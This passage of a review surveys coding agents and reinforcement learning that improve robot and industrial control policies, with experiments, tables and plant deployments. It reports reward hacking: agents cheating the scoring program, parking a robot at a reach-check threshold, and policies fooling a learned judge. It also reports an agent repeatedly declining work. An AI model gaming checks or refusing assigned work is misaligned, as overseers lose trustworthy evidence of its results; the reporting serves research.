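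*ENPIRE* defines robot utilization as the share of research time in which a robot is running an experiment. Robots were idle while agents read logs, wrote code, debugged or waited for the language model. As the team grew, use of the graphics processors rose but robot utilization fell, because agents spent more time summarizing each other's branches.

Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The total tokens needed for a successful policy also grew much faster than the time to success fell. A larger team could probably save both tokens and robot time if one agent read all the results and assigned the next experiments, though the researchers designed this team to work without a central coordinator.

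### Keeping what the agents learned

After the pin experiments, the researchers asked the agents to write down what had worked. They gave this summary, but not the old recordings or trained networks, to agents starting on the graphics card task. *ENPIRE* reports a high success rate on the new task. Notes are an easy way to carry experience between tasks that share a difficulty, which here was lining up a part with a narrow opening.

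*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026), another Nvidia project, is built around such notes. For each task, a coding agent writes an ordinary program to serve as the policy, instead of training a neural network. The program finds objects, plans movements and closes the gripper by calling ready-made functions, some of which use neural networks. When the program fails, the agent can read it and change the faulty line, which nobody can do with the weights of a VLA.

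The agent needs more than the result to find the faulty line, so ASPIRE records an *execution trace*, which lists every function call with its inputs, its output, any error, and camera images from just before and after. In one simulated household task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It saw the radio but never reached it. The trace showed that the vision functions had worked but the navigation function kept returning a planning error. The agent checked the destinations and found that they were within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, an area the collision-avoidance software blocked the robot from entering.

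The agent wrote a routine that tries approaching from several angles, and the robot picked up the radio. Without the trace, an agent might have spent hours improving the grasp. The agent then turned the repair into a *skill*, a short note for other agents that describes the symptom, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with code.

A second agent has to reproduce the success before the skill enters the shared library, but this check happens only once. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that skills can become outdated or misleading as the library grows.

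When repairing one program isn't enough, ASPIRE writes several different programs, tests them and bases the next set on the best. This *evolutionary search* helps when the original approach was wrong.

### How much the debugging adds

The main tests used LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with objects moved to new positions or instructions changed. For each task, the agent debugged its program on 15 starting arrangements. Lu and colleagues then tested the finished program on 50 others.

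With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE averaged 72%. An earlier coding agent that wrote a new program for every arrangement averaged 18%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 13%. The comparison with π0.5 favours ASPIRE, because ASPIRE had practised each changed task before the test and π0.5 had not. The results show that an agent can adapt a program to new conditions with a few trials, but not that programs generally beat trained policies.

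ASPIRE's own components give a clearer comparison. Programs written without debugging succeeded 14% of the time. Adding debugging with traces raised this to 62%, and then adding evolutionary search raised it to 72%. Lu and colleagues credit the first gain to the traces. However, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a review of the field by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), notes that the 62% version also had the skill library. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the traces from that of the library.

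Changing the language model made a bigger difference than evolutionary search. On the same 60 tasks, debugging without the search reached 96% with Claude Opus 5, 98% with GPT-6 Astra and 99% with Opus 5.5. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, success rose from 9% with Opus 4.6 to 100% with Opus 5.5, with no change to the robot or its set of functions.

The stronger models also tried different strategies. In one task, the robot had to put a book under a shelf that was too low for a hand holding the book upright. With Opus 4.6, the robot carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. With Opus 5.5, it knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked 68% of the time.

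This is good evidence that progress in software agents can quickly improve robots, although the increase from 62% to 99% came from outside ASPIRE's loop.

The gains can be cheap in simulation. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE used about 176 simulated attempts and $11 of model time per task. At two minutes per attempt, a real robot would need about six hours for the same number of attempts, which is easily feasible for one task if the robot can judge and reset its own attempts.

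### Whether a larger library keeps helping

To test the library alone, Lu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 longer tasks it had not practised and allowed no debugging. They varied how many earlier tasks had contributed to the library.

| Earlier tasks in the library | Objects moved | Instructions changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
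| 90 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

These results are the best evidence in the project that experience with some tasks helps with others, but the gains shrank as the library grew. Each ten earlier tasks added 3.6 points at first, then 3.1, then 2.3. Success on individual tasks was also erratic, and a skill that helps one program can evidently make another worse. On a task that involved putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the success rate was 78% with an empty library, 2% with skills from 50 tasks and 70% with skills from 90.

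The library may matter less as models improve, because a model that can find a repair itself has less need of a note about it. On ten LIBERO-Pro tasks that allowed debugging, Opus 5 scored 91% when it started without a library and 97% in runs that carried skills from task to task. The corresponding scores were 94% and 97% for GPT-6 Astra, and 99% and 97% for Opus 5.5. These were separate runs, so small differences could be chance.

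After the library was complete, Lu and colleagues also returned to five tasks with low scores. Four improved, one of them from 0% to 72%. But the agent had more time to debug, so some of this gain might have come without the library.

### ASPIRE on real robots

Lu and colleagues tested three skills from simulation on a real two-armed robot. The robot differed from the simulated arm and had its own set of functions, so the agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had to write and debug a new program instead of just copying the code. The agent did this either with the matching skill as guidance or without it.

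| Task | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 million | 5 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 62 million | 7 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 335 million | 82 million |

The skills reduced token use every time. The success rates are less certain than 20 trials suggest, because all the trials in a cell test the same debugged program, and repeating the debugging might have produced a better or worse one. The researchers also picked the matching skills themselves, while an agent working alone would have to find them in the library.

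In one demonstration, GPT-6 Astra looked at the faces of a Rubik's Cube, got a list of moves from a standard solving program, and carried them out with two grippers. It wrote down what it learned, such as how to hold two layers steady while turning the third and how to recover from a slip.

| Episode | Face turns | Total time | Time per turn | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 51 minutes | 17 minutes | no |
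| 2 | 5 | 39 minutes | 8 minutes | yes |
| 3 | 25 | 77 minutes | 3 minutes | yes |

The estimated cost of the model fell from $16.85 a turn to $2.89. Some of the improvement comes from averaging over turns. Inspecting the cube takes time whether the solution needs five turns or 25, so longer episodes look more efficient. The experiment also had only three episodes and no comparison run in which the agent couldn't keep notes. Even so, the agent went from failing to solve the cube to completing 25 turns without any network being retrained.

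People still gave the agent initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes. In simulation, ASPIRE gets its success check and resets automatically. On hardware, Lu and colleagues list both as unsolved problems, along with safety monitoring and keeping cameras and joints calibrated. ENPIRE's first stage supplies most of what is missing, so combining the two projects would be a natural next step.

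Checks in simulation take little effort but aren't always correct. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of another robot coding agent in which about a quarter of the failed episodes involved a test that contradicted the instruction or required something it never mentioned. They also cite a benchmark in which the best of 13 learned judges based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of only 77%. They conclude that trustworthy evidence about what a program does is becoming the limiting factor, since writing the program now takes little effort.

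### Agents that cheat

In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improves a whole set of program files in simulation before the robot uses them. The agent cheated in early attempts, as coding agents also do in software, so the researchers separated it from the scoring program and from the simulator's hidden information.

RHO's final programs succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%) on Robosuite, another simulated benchmark. The previous best coding agent succeeded in 68.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. RHO's advantage is that its programs run without a language model, while the earlier agent could call one as many as 66 times in a single trial. Calling a model this often is slow and expensive, a problem Qin and colleagues also point to when GPT-6 Astra controls a robot directly. Having the model write the program in advance avoids most of this delay and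 expense.

Agents can't tamper with ENPIRE's locked success check, but they could still exploit any mistakes in it, such as a rule that accepts a pin that is only halfway in. Someone therefore has to watch some of the attempts that pass, even though this stage is designed to run without people.

### What the loop improves

ENPIRE improves the robot's policy and the code that trains it. ASPIRE improves control programs and a library of notes, and RHO improves program files. The coding agent's own neural network doesn't change in any of these projects. Before an ordinary ENPIRE session, the researchers delete the old recordings, logs and trained networks, so the agent begins the next task no more capable than before unless someone gives it notes.

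In *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one coding agent operated a simulated robot through a 3D display, and another revised the instructions, tools and control rules in the first agent's harness. A revision replaced the current version only if it did better on the same 100 trials. After 30 rounds, the success rate on tasks that the second agent had never seen rose from 51% to 67%.

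They then added a VLA that the first agent could call, and trained the VLA on the resulting recordings. On a benchmark of 50 kitchen tasks, the VLA's success rate when working alone rose from 57.4% to 62.2%. With the improved harness, the system reached 71.2%. The agent's work had therefore improved the robot's policy even when it ran without the agent, and Wei and colleagues could start revising the harness again from a stronger policy. An experiment with 123 rounds of such changes, described in the next section, gives reason for caution about how long gains like these continue.

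The coding agents in this experiment stayed the same too. Li and colleagues cite an October 2026 survey that found no robot project with independently verified *recursive* self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. To test for it, researchers would need to train a coding agent on records of its robot experiments, then measure whether it ran the next experiments better than a copy without that training. Robotics laboratories can't retrain most of the models with the best results, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights. They could run this test with Kimi K3, which has public weights and reached 78% on ten of the LIBERO-Pro tasks.

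## Why accepted improvements may not add up

A coding agent can spend weeks making changes that pass their tests while the robot gets no better at its task. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang Jiaming, 2026) describes an experiment in which this happened and tries to explain why.

### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

Wang, of the National University of Singapore, gave coding agents a simulated robot that had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The task takes about fifteen steps, and the robot can't see the condiments at the start. The agents wrote the task program and improved a library of skills, such as finding an object or grasping it. They could also install outside models, for example one that outlines objects in an image. People could repair the harness but couldn't write any robot code.

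In each round, the robot attempted its tasks, and an evaluation program checked every step using the simulator's hidden information. An agent then proposed changes, each of which first had to fix the recorded failure in a replay. The harness then compared the old and new versions on fresh scenes and on a task the agent never saw.

Wang later added two simpler tasks, moving an item from the counter to a cabinet or to the sink.

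| Task | Completed rollouts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 486 | 0 |
| Cabinet | 256 | 0 |
| Sink | 230 | 14 |

Nine of the 14 successes on the sink task included failed steps. For example, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink. Yet the harness accepted 57 changes to the skill library, 51 of them to perception. People also made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change.

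The agents did make one clear discovery. At first, the robot kept choosing objects that resembled the missing condiments, and the agent tried to fix this by ranking the candidates better. Then Wang corrected the evaluation program so that it reported when no camera could see the target. The agent asked for a model that plans where to look, found a bug in the one it received, and built a search skill around the repaired version. By round 16, the robot looked around when it couldn't see its target.

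### How one weak step hides the others

Wang models a task as a chain of steps:

task success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₅

Each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did. If one step improves and the others stay the same, then:

change in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at the step × chance of finishing after it

Suppose the first step works 40% of the time and each of the other fourteen works 90% of the time. The task success rate is then 0.4 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 9%. The table shows what happens in 100 rollouts and how much halving the failure rate of a single step would help.

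| Step | Rollouts that reach it | Failures at this step | Task success after halving its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 16.0% |
| 5 | 29 | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| 10 | 17 | 1.7 | 9.7% |
| 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 9.7% |

Improving step 15 raises overall success exactly as much as the same proportional improvement to step 5, because the steps' success rates are multiplied together. But an agent gets less evidence about later steps. It sees 35 times as many failures at step one as at step ten, so it mostly works on step one. Wang calls this *frontier lock*.

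Working on the weakest step first makes sense if the agent can fix it, but in the kitchen it couldn't. Once all three tasks were running, 57% of fridge rollouts failed at the first step and only 2.7% got past the fourth. In round 118, the agent improved the grasp, and the gain held up in repeated tests on new scenes. But none of the next 60 rollouts succeeded, because the robot rarely completed the steps around the grasp.

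In the example, halving the failure rates of all fourteen later steps would raise task success to 20%, more than halving the first step's failure rate would. But each of these improvements is hard to detect by itself. Halving the failure rate of one later step raises task success only from 9.2% to 9.7%, and by the formula used earlier for comparing two policies, detecting that rise would take about 52,000 rollouts of each version. Scoring only step ten would reduce this to about 2,500 rollouts, most of which would never reach the step. If every rollout began at step ten, about 430 would be enough.

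The reset programs in *ENPIRE* use this by placing the robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as inserting a pin. *AdaRSI* (2026) also works on single steps. Its agent first tries other instructions and starting poses for a failing step. If these don't help, it collects training data for the step, trains a temporary copy of the policy on that data, and measures the copy's success from matched starting conditions.

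When a trial starts partway through a task, the reset program may set the pin straighter than the robot would hold it after picking it up itself, so a policy can do well in the trial and badly in the full task. Engineers still need some complete rollouts to check for this. Wang recommends starting trials at the step that changed but hasn't tested the idea.

### Three conditions for a useful change

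Wang argues that a change can help only if the agent gets a correct description of the failure, is allowed to change what needs fixing, and is evaluated with a test that can detect the improvement.

Software often meets all three conditions. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that tried to write a program with a single 22.8-kilobyte command when the limit was about 16 kilobytes. A second agent, which edits the first one's harness, changed it so that long commands were sent in pieces. When Claude Opus 5.5 made such edits, the score rose from 85.8 to 91.3 on tasks it hadn't used to make them. Wang's robot violated each of the three conditions at some point.

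A spherical reach test violated the first condition. The evaluation program counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agent learned to park the robot at this limit, with 276 recorded "successes" between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The arm couldn't grasp from there, so the failure appeared only at the next step. The robot could also have raised its torso to reach the top shelf, but the agent's description of the robot left this out. Agents reported missing information of this kind 34 times.

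The second failed on the phrase "the top shelf". One of the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was highest. Another accepted the whole phrase but marked several shelves at once. The agent could only change code, so it wrote geometric rules to identify the top shelf. The skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts on two recorded scenes, the rules fixed one scene every time but never fixed the other.

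A small vision-language model could have helped. Wang tried one on four recorded camera views, and it identified the top shelf correctly in all of them. The coding agent could also interpret images and had seen pictures of these failures, but the robot couldn't call it. The agent also couldn't add a step to the chain, such as raising the torso and looking again. ENPIRE's agents had more freedom. In a simulated kitchen, one improved a VLA's success rate by making the robot hover above an object before the VLA tried to grasp it.

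The third condition failed because the replay test used so few scenes. It required a change to fix 60% of the recorded cases, but there were usually only one or two. Fixing one of two cases is only 50%, so a change had to fix both to pass. Over the whole run, 119 changes fixed at least one recorded case but were rejected at this test or a later one. Other tests were too lenient. Between rounds 40 and 65, the harness accepted 22 changes that neither won nor lost any comparisons on fresh scenes. The comparisons were also noisy. When the harness reran 36 pairs in which the old and new versions had given different results, 16 of the differences disappeared.

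### What people had to repair

Most of the 113 repairs concerned what the agents were told, what they remembered and what they were rewarded for. The worst memory fault affected 88 proposals that contained requests for new models. The harness wrongly treated these proposals as robot code and recorded them as failed attempts because they didn't move the robot. The agent later declined 15 times to work on the top shelf because it treated its request as already on file.

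Even when agents installed a new model, nobody was responsible for connecting it to the robot. They installed 11 between rounds 114 and 121, including several meant to identify the top shelf, but the robot's programs never used any of them. The evidence also stopped changing. Each task used the same four starting scenes, and the fridge and cabinet results were identical from round 90 to round 102.

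The wording of the instructions mattered more than expected. After Wang added a warning that the tests reject fixes for one particular scene, the agents made no edits in eight attempts. They made edits in 11 of 12 attempts once Wang rewrote the paragraph to explain that failed attempts could inform later ones.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes gains in what a robot can do from gains in the process that improves the robot. In Wang's experiment, people made most of the improvements to that process, although the agents had often found the faults first. Wang proposes treating an agent's reasons for refusing a task as bug reports, and letting agents propose harness repairs that must pass separate tests.

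The experiment records one failure in detail but doesn't measure how often such loops fail. Wang, the sole author, ran it once, in simulation, with one kitchen layout. Wang switched language models partway through and later raised the new model's reasoning effort, and the harness changed throughout, so nobody can tell how much each problem mattered. Wang's recommendations are also untested, though for most of them Wang proposes an experiment that could prove them wrong.

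Wang's conclusion that the agent was rarely the bottleneck is plausible for the top shelf, where a better programmer would still have had the wrong tools, but it may not hold elsewhere. For example, ASPIRE did far better on shorter simulated tasks when a stronger language model took over the debugging.

### A loop whose gains did add up

*RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a loop that improves a robot's policy and its harness together. The policy, based on π0.5, attempts a set of simulated tasks. After each failure, GPT-6 Astra tries three kinds of repair in parallel, starting from the point of failure where possible: writing code alone, using a human demonstration as a guide, and combining code with calls to the policy.

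The policy then trains on the successful attempts. If a failed movement and its repair began from the same state, the policy also learns to prefer the repair. In the first round, training with these comparisons raised the policy's success rate to 32%, compared with 20% when it only copied successes. A new policy or harness replaces the old one only if it does better on the same development tasks from the same starting states.

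Over eight rounds, the policy's success rate on LIBERO-Pro rose from 11.0% to 84.1% in starting scenes that the loop hadn't practised. Success reached 90.5% when the harness was also used. Improving both parts worked better than improving either alone. The policy's lead over a version trained with a fixed harness grew from 10 percentage points after one round to 14 after two and 19 after three.

These gains clearly accumulated, but they may not have compounded. The failure rate fell by 24% in the first round, then by 16% and 17%, and by an average of 20% in each of the last five, so progress was steady but did not accelerate. The coding agent's cost fell from $431 to $99 a round, which made each further cut in failures cheaper, but there were also far fewer failures left to repair.

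Several differences could explain why this loop succeeded and Wang's didn't. The tasks were shorter, and the policy could already do some of them. Repairs began where the robot had failed, so a weak first step didn't hide later steps. The agent's discoveries could also change the policy, not just the code around it. These differences fit Wang's three conditions, but nobody has tested which mattered most.

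Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a real Unitree robot. A policy trained on 120 automatically collected demonstrations succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, and one trained on 200 human demonstrations succeeded in 32, so the two did about equally well. After each failure, an operator had to put the robot and objects back roughly where they had been before it.

### When successes and mistakes rise together

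A simulator can check success exactly, but a real robot may depend on a learned model to judge whether it succeeded. Luo and colleagues show that training a policy against such a model can teach it to make a particular mistake even as the policy's success rate rises.

In one experiment, a policy had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a learned judge called Robometer scored its attempts. For comparison, other copies of the policy were trained with the simulator's true result as the reward. All training took place in simulation, and the policies were then tested on a real arm.

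| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True result | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

An engineer watching only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand, because when given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that accomplished little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

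Suppose 20% of attempts open the right drawer, 15% open the wrong one and 65% open neither. The judge gives the first two the same high score, and training triples their weight relative to the third. After rescaling to 100%, the right drawer rises to 35% and the wrong one to 26%. The wrong drawer becomes more common without outscoring the right one, because it still scores higher than opening neither.

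Engineers can therefore check for the problem before training by scoring attempts from the starting policy. Luo and colleagues found that this check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies. In one, it identified which of three object placements would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of that mistake from 20% to 69%.

The correction redraws each recorded scene with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position. The wrong drawer then appears as it was before the attempt, so opening it no longer raises the score. This needs no human labels. Redrawing the scene is easy in a simulator but harder with video from a real camera.

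Other judges have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail as judges mainly because the policy learns to look as if it is making progress without completing the task.

### When to replace the current policy

Even an accurate judge can accept a version that scored well by luck. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Hang Yu, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model manages training and testing in simulation. In an early run, the goal was to raise a small VLA's success rate on ten tasks above 70%. In round two, one version succeeded in 63% of 100 attempts, compared with the starting policy's recorded 55%, and became the champion. No later version beat it, but over 1,200 attempts its success rate was only 56.5%.

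A result like this is likely when a loop tests many versions and keeps the best score. Yu calculates that the best of 27 measurements, each based on 100 attempts, will be almost 10 points too high on average.

Yu's *promotion gate*, the rule for replacing the champion, now requires a larger gain:

gain ≥ 1.5 × 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁ + 2) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂ + 2)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of attempts by the two policies. Each *p* is a success rate calculated after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes small samples less misleading. With 100 attempts each and success rates near 56%, the new policy's success rate must be about 20 percentage points higher. A smaller gain leads to a second comparison, in which both policies start from the same scenes. The operator can also set a fixed minimum gain, which Yu raised from 8 points to 12.

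The table combines results from Yu's simulations with estimates based on the same assumptions. It covers immediate promotion after 100 attempts with each policy.

| Gain required | Promotes a policy that is no better | At least one such error in 20 independent comparisons | Promotes a policy that is truly 8 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 14% | 95% | 53% |
| 12 points | 5% | 63% | 31% |
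| About 20 points | 0.2% | 4% | 5% |

A strict gate prevents false promotions but also rejects most real improvements of this size. More attempts help, but repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping as soon as the result looks favourable raises the false-promotion rate to 16%. *Sequential tests* allow early stopping without this increase. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for comparing robot policies, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended the approach to scores that give partial credit.

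In Yu's simulations, one sequential test detected 86% of true 8-point gains after an average of 700 attempts. At two minutes each, that would take a real robot about 23 hours. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that testing each candidate also requires resets and supervision and wears the robot, so a revision's benefit has to be evident within few trials. Small gains on real robots will therefore often go undetected.

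Yu also tested whether the gates choose good policies. The test used eight versions saved during one training run, with five tasks for choosing between them and five others for the final score. Taking the last version without measuring anything gave 60.0% on the final tasks. Choosing at random among measured versions gave about 54%, as did Yu's sequential gate. The 12-point gate gave 50.0%, although it made 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with 0.005 to 0.021 for the 8-point rule.

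The strictest gate did worst partly because it rarely replaced an old policy. The two sets of tasks also favoured different versions, so a high score on the first set did not reliably predict a high score on the second. Yu accepts that the loop did not choose better than a person would have, and claims only that it can run unattended with few false promotions. The comparison favours taking the last version, because this policy was at its best when training ended. Yu expects the opposite result when a policy gets worse late in training, but has measured only this run.

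## Learning loops in factories, process plants and laboratories

Companies have to be more cautious about new control software in a chemical plant than Yu's promotion gates require for new policies, because a bad version can spoil the product or stop production. A plant also supplies experience far more slowly than a fleet of robots, and a company can't build dozens more distillation columns to learn faster. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. That is about 35,000 adjustments a year, roughly as many attempts as AGIBOT's 96 phone-packing robots could make in a day.

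These conditions affect every step of the loop:

| Step | Robot at a test bench | Running chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The policy can try clumsy movements | Bad settings waste energy or ruin the product |
| Judge | The result is clear within seconds or minutes | The effect may take hours to appear, mixed with the effects of weather and raw materials |
| Reset | A person or script restores the scene | Nobody can restore an earlier state, because the process runs continuously |
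| Update | The policy trains on its own attempts | The policy trains mostly in a simulator |
| Redeploy | The robot loads new weights between attempts | Engineers test and approve the new version and keep the old one ready |

### Controlling valves within fixed limits

Most industrial automation uses feedback without learning. The most common device, a PID controller, compares a measurement such as a tank's liquid level with a target called the *set-point*. It moves a valve according to how large the difference is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control coordinates several such controllers using a model of the plant. An RL policy can choose the set-points for these controllers or, as at ENEOS, choose the valve positions directly.

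The reward has to balance competing aims. For a distillation column, a simple version could be:

reward = −(*a* × deviation from the target level) − (*b* × steam used)

Suppose one policy keeps the level within 2% of its target with 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and another keeps it within 4% with 7 tonnes. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the first scores −7 and the second −7.5. If steam becomes more expensive and engineers raise *b* to 1, the scores become −12 and −11, so the second policy is now better. *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026) describes an RL agent at Saudi Aramco that worked on a unit for separating natural gas liquids and learned how the best compromise between production and energy use changes with prices.

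Conventional software then limits what the policy can do. If the policy's output would open a valve to 62% and the limit is 60%, the valve opens to 60%. Separate interlocks shut equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous, whatever the policy does.

Google DeepMind made this kind of control well known through its work on cooling Google's data centres. In 2016 it reported cutting the energy used for cooling by up to 40% by using neural networks to recommend settings to operators. By 2018 the software was adjusting the settings itself, within limits that a local control system checked.

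Learning by trial and error is especially impractical for cooling. In the simulations in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), one training episode covers a year of a building's operation, so a thousand episodes in a real building would take a thousand years. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from working data centres hasn't kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

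### How ENEOS handed over two valves

The column at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS had tried to automate the two valves with conventional methods, but the level had to stay steady while the column recovered as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather kept disturbing it. The company worked with Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and introduced RL in three stages:

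1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the policy practised there. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained it again.
2. For six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted into the control system.
3. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

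The long review was important because a simulator built from plant records is least reliable for settings that operators have rarely used. Software builds the simulator from two years of such records in Yokogawa's standard procedure, as shown in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025). The policy at Yokkaichi sometimes moved the valves in ways the operators had never considered, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The operators were nervous at first, and several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the policy.

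Yokogawa (2022) announced that the policy had run the column for 35 days in a row, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of testing. Control Global reports that operators never had to take over manually during the first 35 days and that all the product was within the quality limits. The policy has been in routine use for more than four years.

The policy doesn't learn while it runs. Yokogawa improved it using records of how the first version behaved, and the revised version took over after a maintenance shutdown in 2022. Staff at the plant later worked on another version, which they hoped would keep the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They planned to return to the existing version if the new one didn't work. Experience from the plant improves the policy, but people decide when to retrain it and when to install the result.

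### What plants have saved

The table includes two systems that don't use RL, to show what other software can achieve.

| Site | What the software does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan | An RL policy controls two valves | About 40% less steam than with manual control |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Several RL agents control the removal of acid gases | 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5% less electricity |
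| Evonik Oxeno, Germany and Belgium | A model recommends settings, and operators decide | 6% less steam in one distillation process |
| A maker of frozen french fries | Software selects the most efficient refrigeration equipment | 17% higher energy efficiency, saving about $130,000 a year at each site |

The ENEOS figure compares RL with operators working by hand on a process the company chose because conventional control had failed there. Other processes probably have less room for improvement. The evidence also comes from interested parties. An ENEOS manager presented the results at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa supported Control Global's article about them. Still, a plant probably wouldn't keep using the policy for four years if it caused trouble.

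Yokogawa (2025) calls the Fadhili results initial, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them. The agents there also trained in a simulator before they controlled the plant.

The evidence from Evonik is the easiest to examine because its researchers published a study. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the model draws on more than a million precomputed simulations, and average daily steam use fell after operators began using it in late 2024. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that a plant can save energy without giving software direct control. The refrigeration result was reported by Rockwell Automation (2026) and comes from a system running on Rockwell equipment.

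Some companies want evidence from an advisory stage before they consider going further. Evonik and Imubit (2026) began a pilot in Singapore in which engineers and operators get advice from models of the plant. Any later deployment would have to follow Evonik's safety and governance procedures.

Such approval is hard to combine with continuous learning. If a policy's weights change every night, engineers won't have tested the version running today. They could instead approve a fixed set of limits and an automatic test for each new version, but a policy could stay within its limits on valve positions and still waste steam.

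appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* describes a system that comes closer to continuous learning. It updates its model of the plant at regular intervals, and operators can change the reward while it is in use. Its developer reports a 60% reduction in a measure of control error.

### Learned robots on production lines

A robot on a production line repeats short tasks many times a day, so it gathers experience much faster than a distillation column. It also has to keep up with the machines and people around it. RECAP's box-folding robots worked in a factory, but other companies have gone further in connecting RL to production.

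In November 2025 AGIBOT announced that it had used RL on a pilot production line with Longcheer, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports the company's claim that robots could learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes and keep working without getting worse. AGIBOT's claims have not been independently confirmed.

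In April 2026 AGIBOT (2026) said its G2 robots were in use on Longcheer's tablet production lines. A Longcheer manager quoted by AAP said integrating them took four months. That is much longer than tens of minutes, but it probably included far more than learning a skill.

From 23 to 28 June, eight of the robots worked around the clock on a Longcheer line, loading, unloading and moving products. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports accuracy within 1 millimetre and a 100% success rate at telling good products from faulty ones. The success rate means little without the number of faulty products. The page also calls the run "prototype validation", which is more modest than AGIBOT's talk of mass production in April. The 2026 announcements are stronger evidence that robots can do factory work with learned skills than that they learn while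 doing it.

### Days of practice with KinetIQ Ascend

The robot maker Humanoid has published much more detail. In its *KinetIQ Ascend*, VLAs trained on demonstrations practised industrial tasks on real two-armed robots for several days.

| Task | Robot time | Success rate | Average duration | Completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 27.2 s to 19.5 s per cycle | 291 to 412 rings |
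| Pick a bottle from a cluttered container and hand it to a person | 3 days | 80% to 98% | 35% shorter | 85% more |
| Lift a tote (a storage box) with both arms | 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | 22.9 s to 12.8 s | 122 to 279 totes |

For the bearing rings, almost all the gain came from shorter cycles, since the robot moved about 2.2 rings per cycle both before and after. After a missed grasp, the robot usually only needed to try again, and no operator had to step in during the evaluation. The hourly figures for totes match what the success rate and average duration would give with no gaps between attempts, so a real line would be slower if the robot had to wait for the next tote.

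Humanoid trained its policies with PPO, which had worked poorly for Physical Intelligence on stored attempts. PPO may have worked better for Humanoid because its robots kept sending fresh attempts at short tasks. If each attempt at lifting a tote took about 18 seconds, four days would allow up to 19,000 attempts, while a typical round of RECAP has a few hundred.

The robots also learned to work faster than the demonstrations. For the bearing rings, Humanoid had the robot carry out its planned movements 25% faster, let practice restore the success rate, and then raised the speed to 50% above the original. Making the full increase in one step would have caused so many failures that practice might not have helped.

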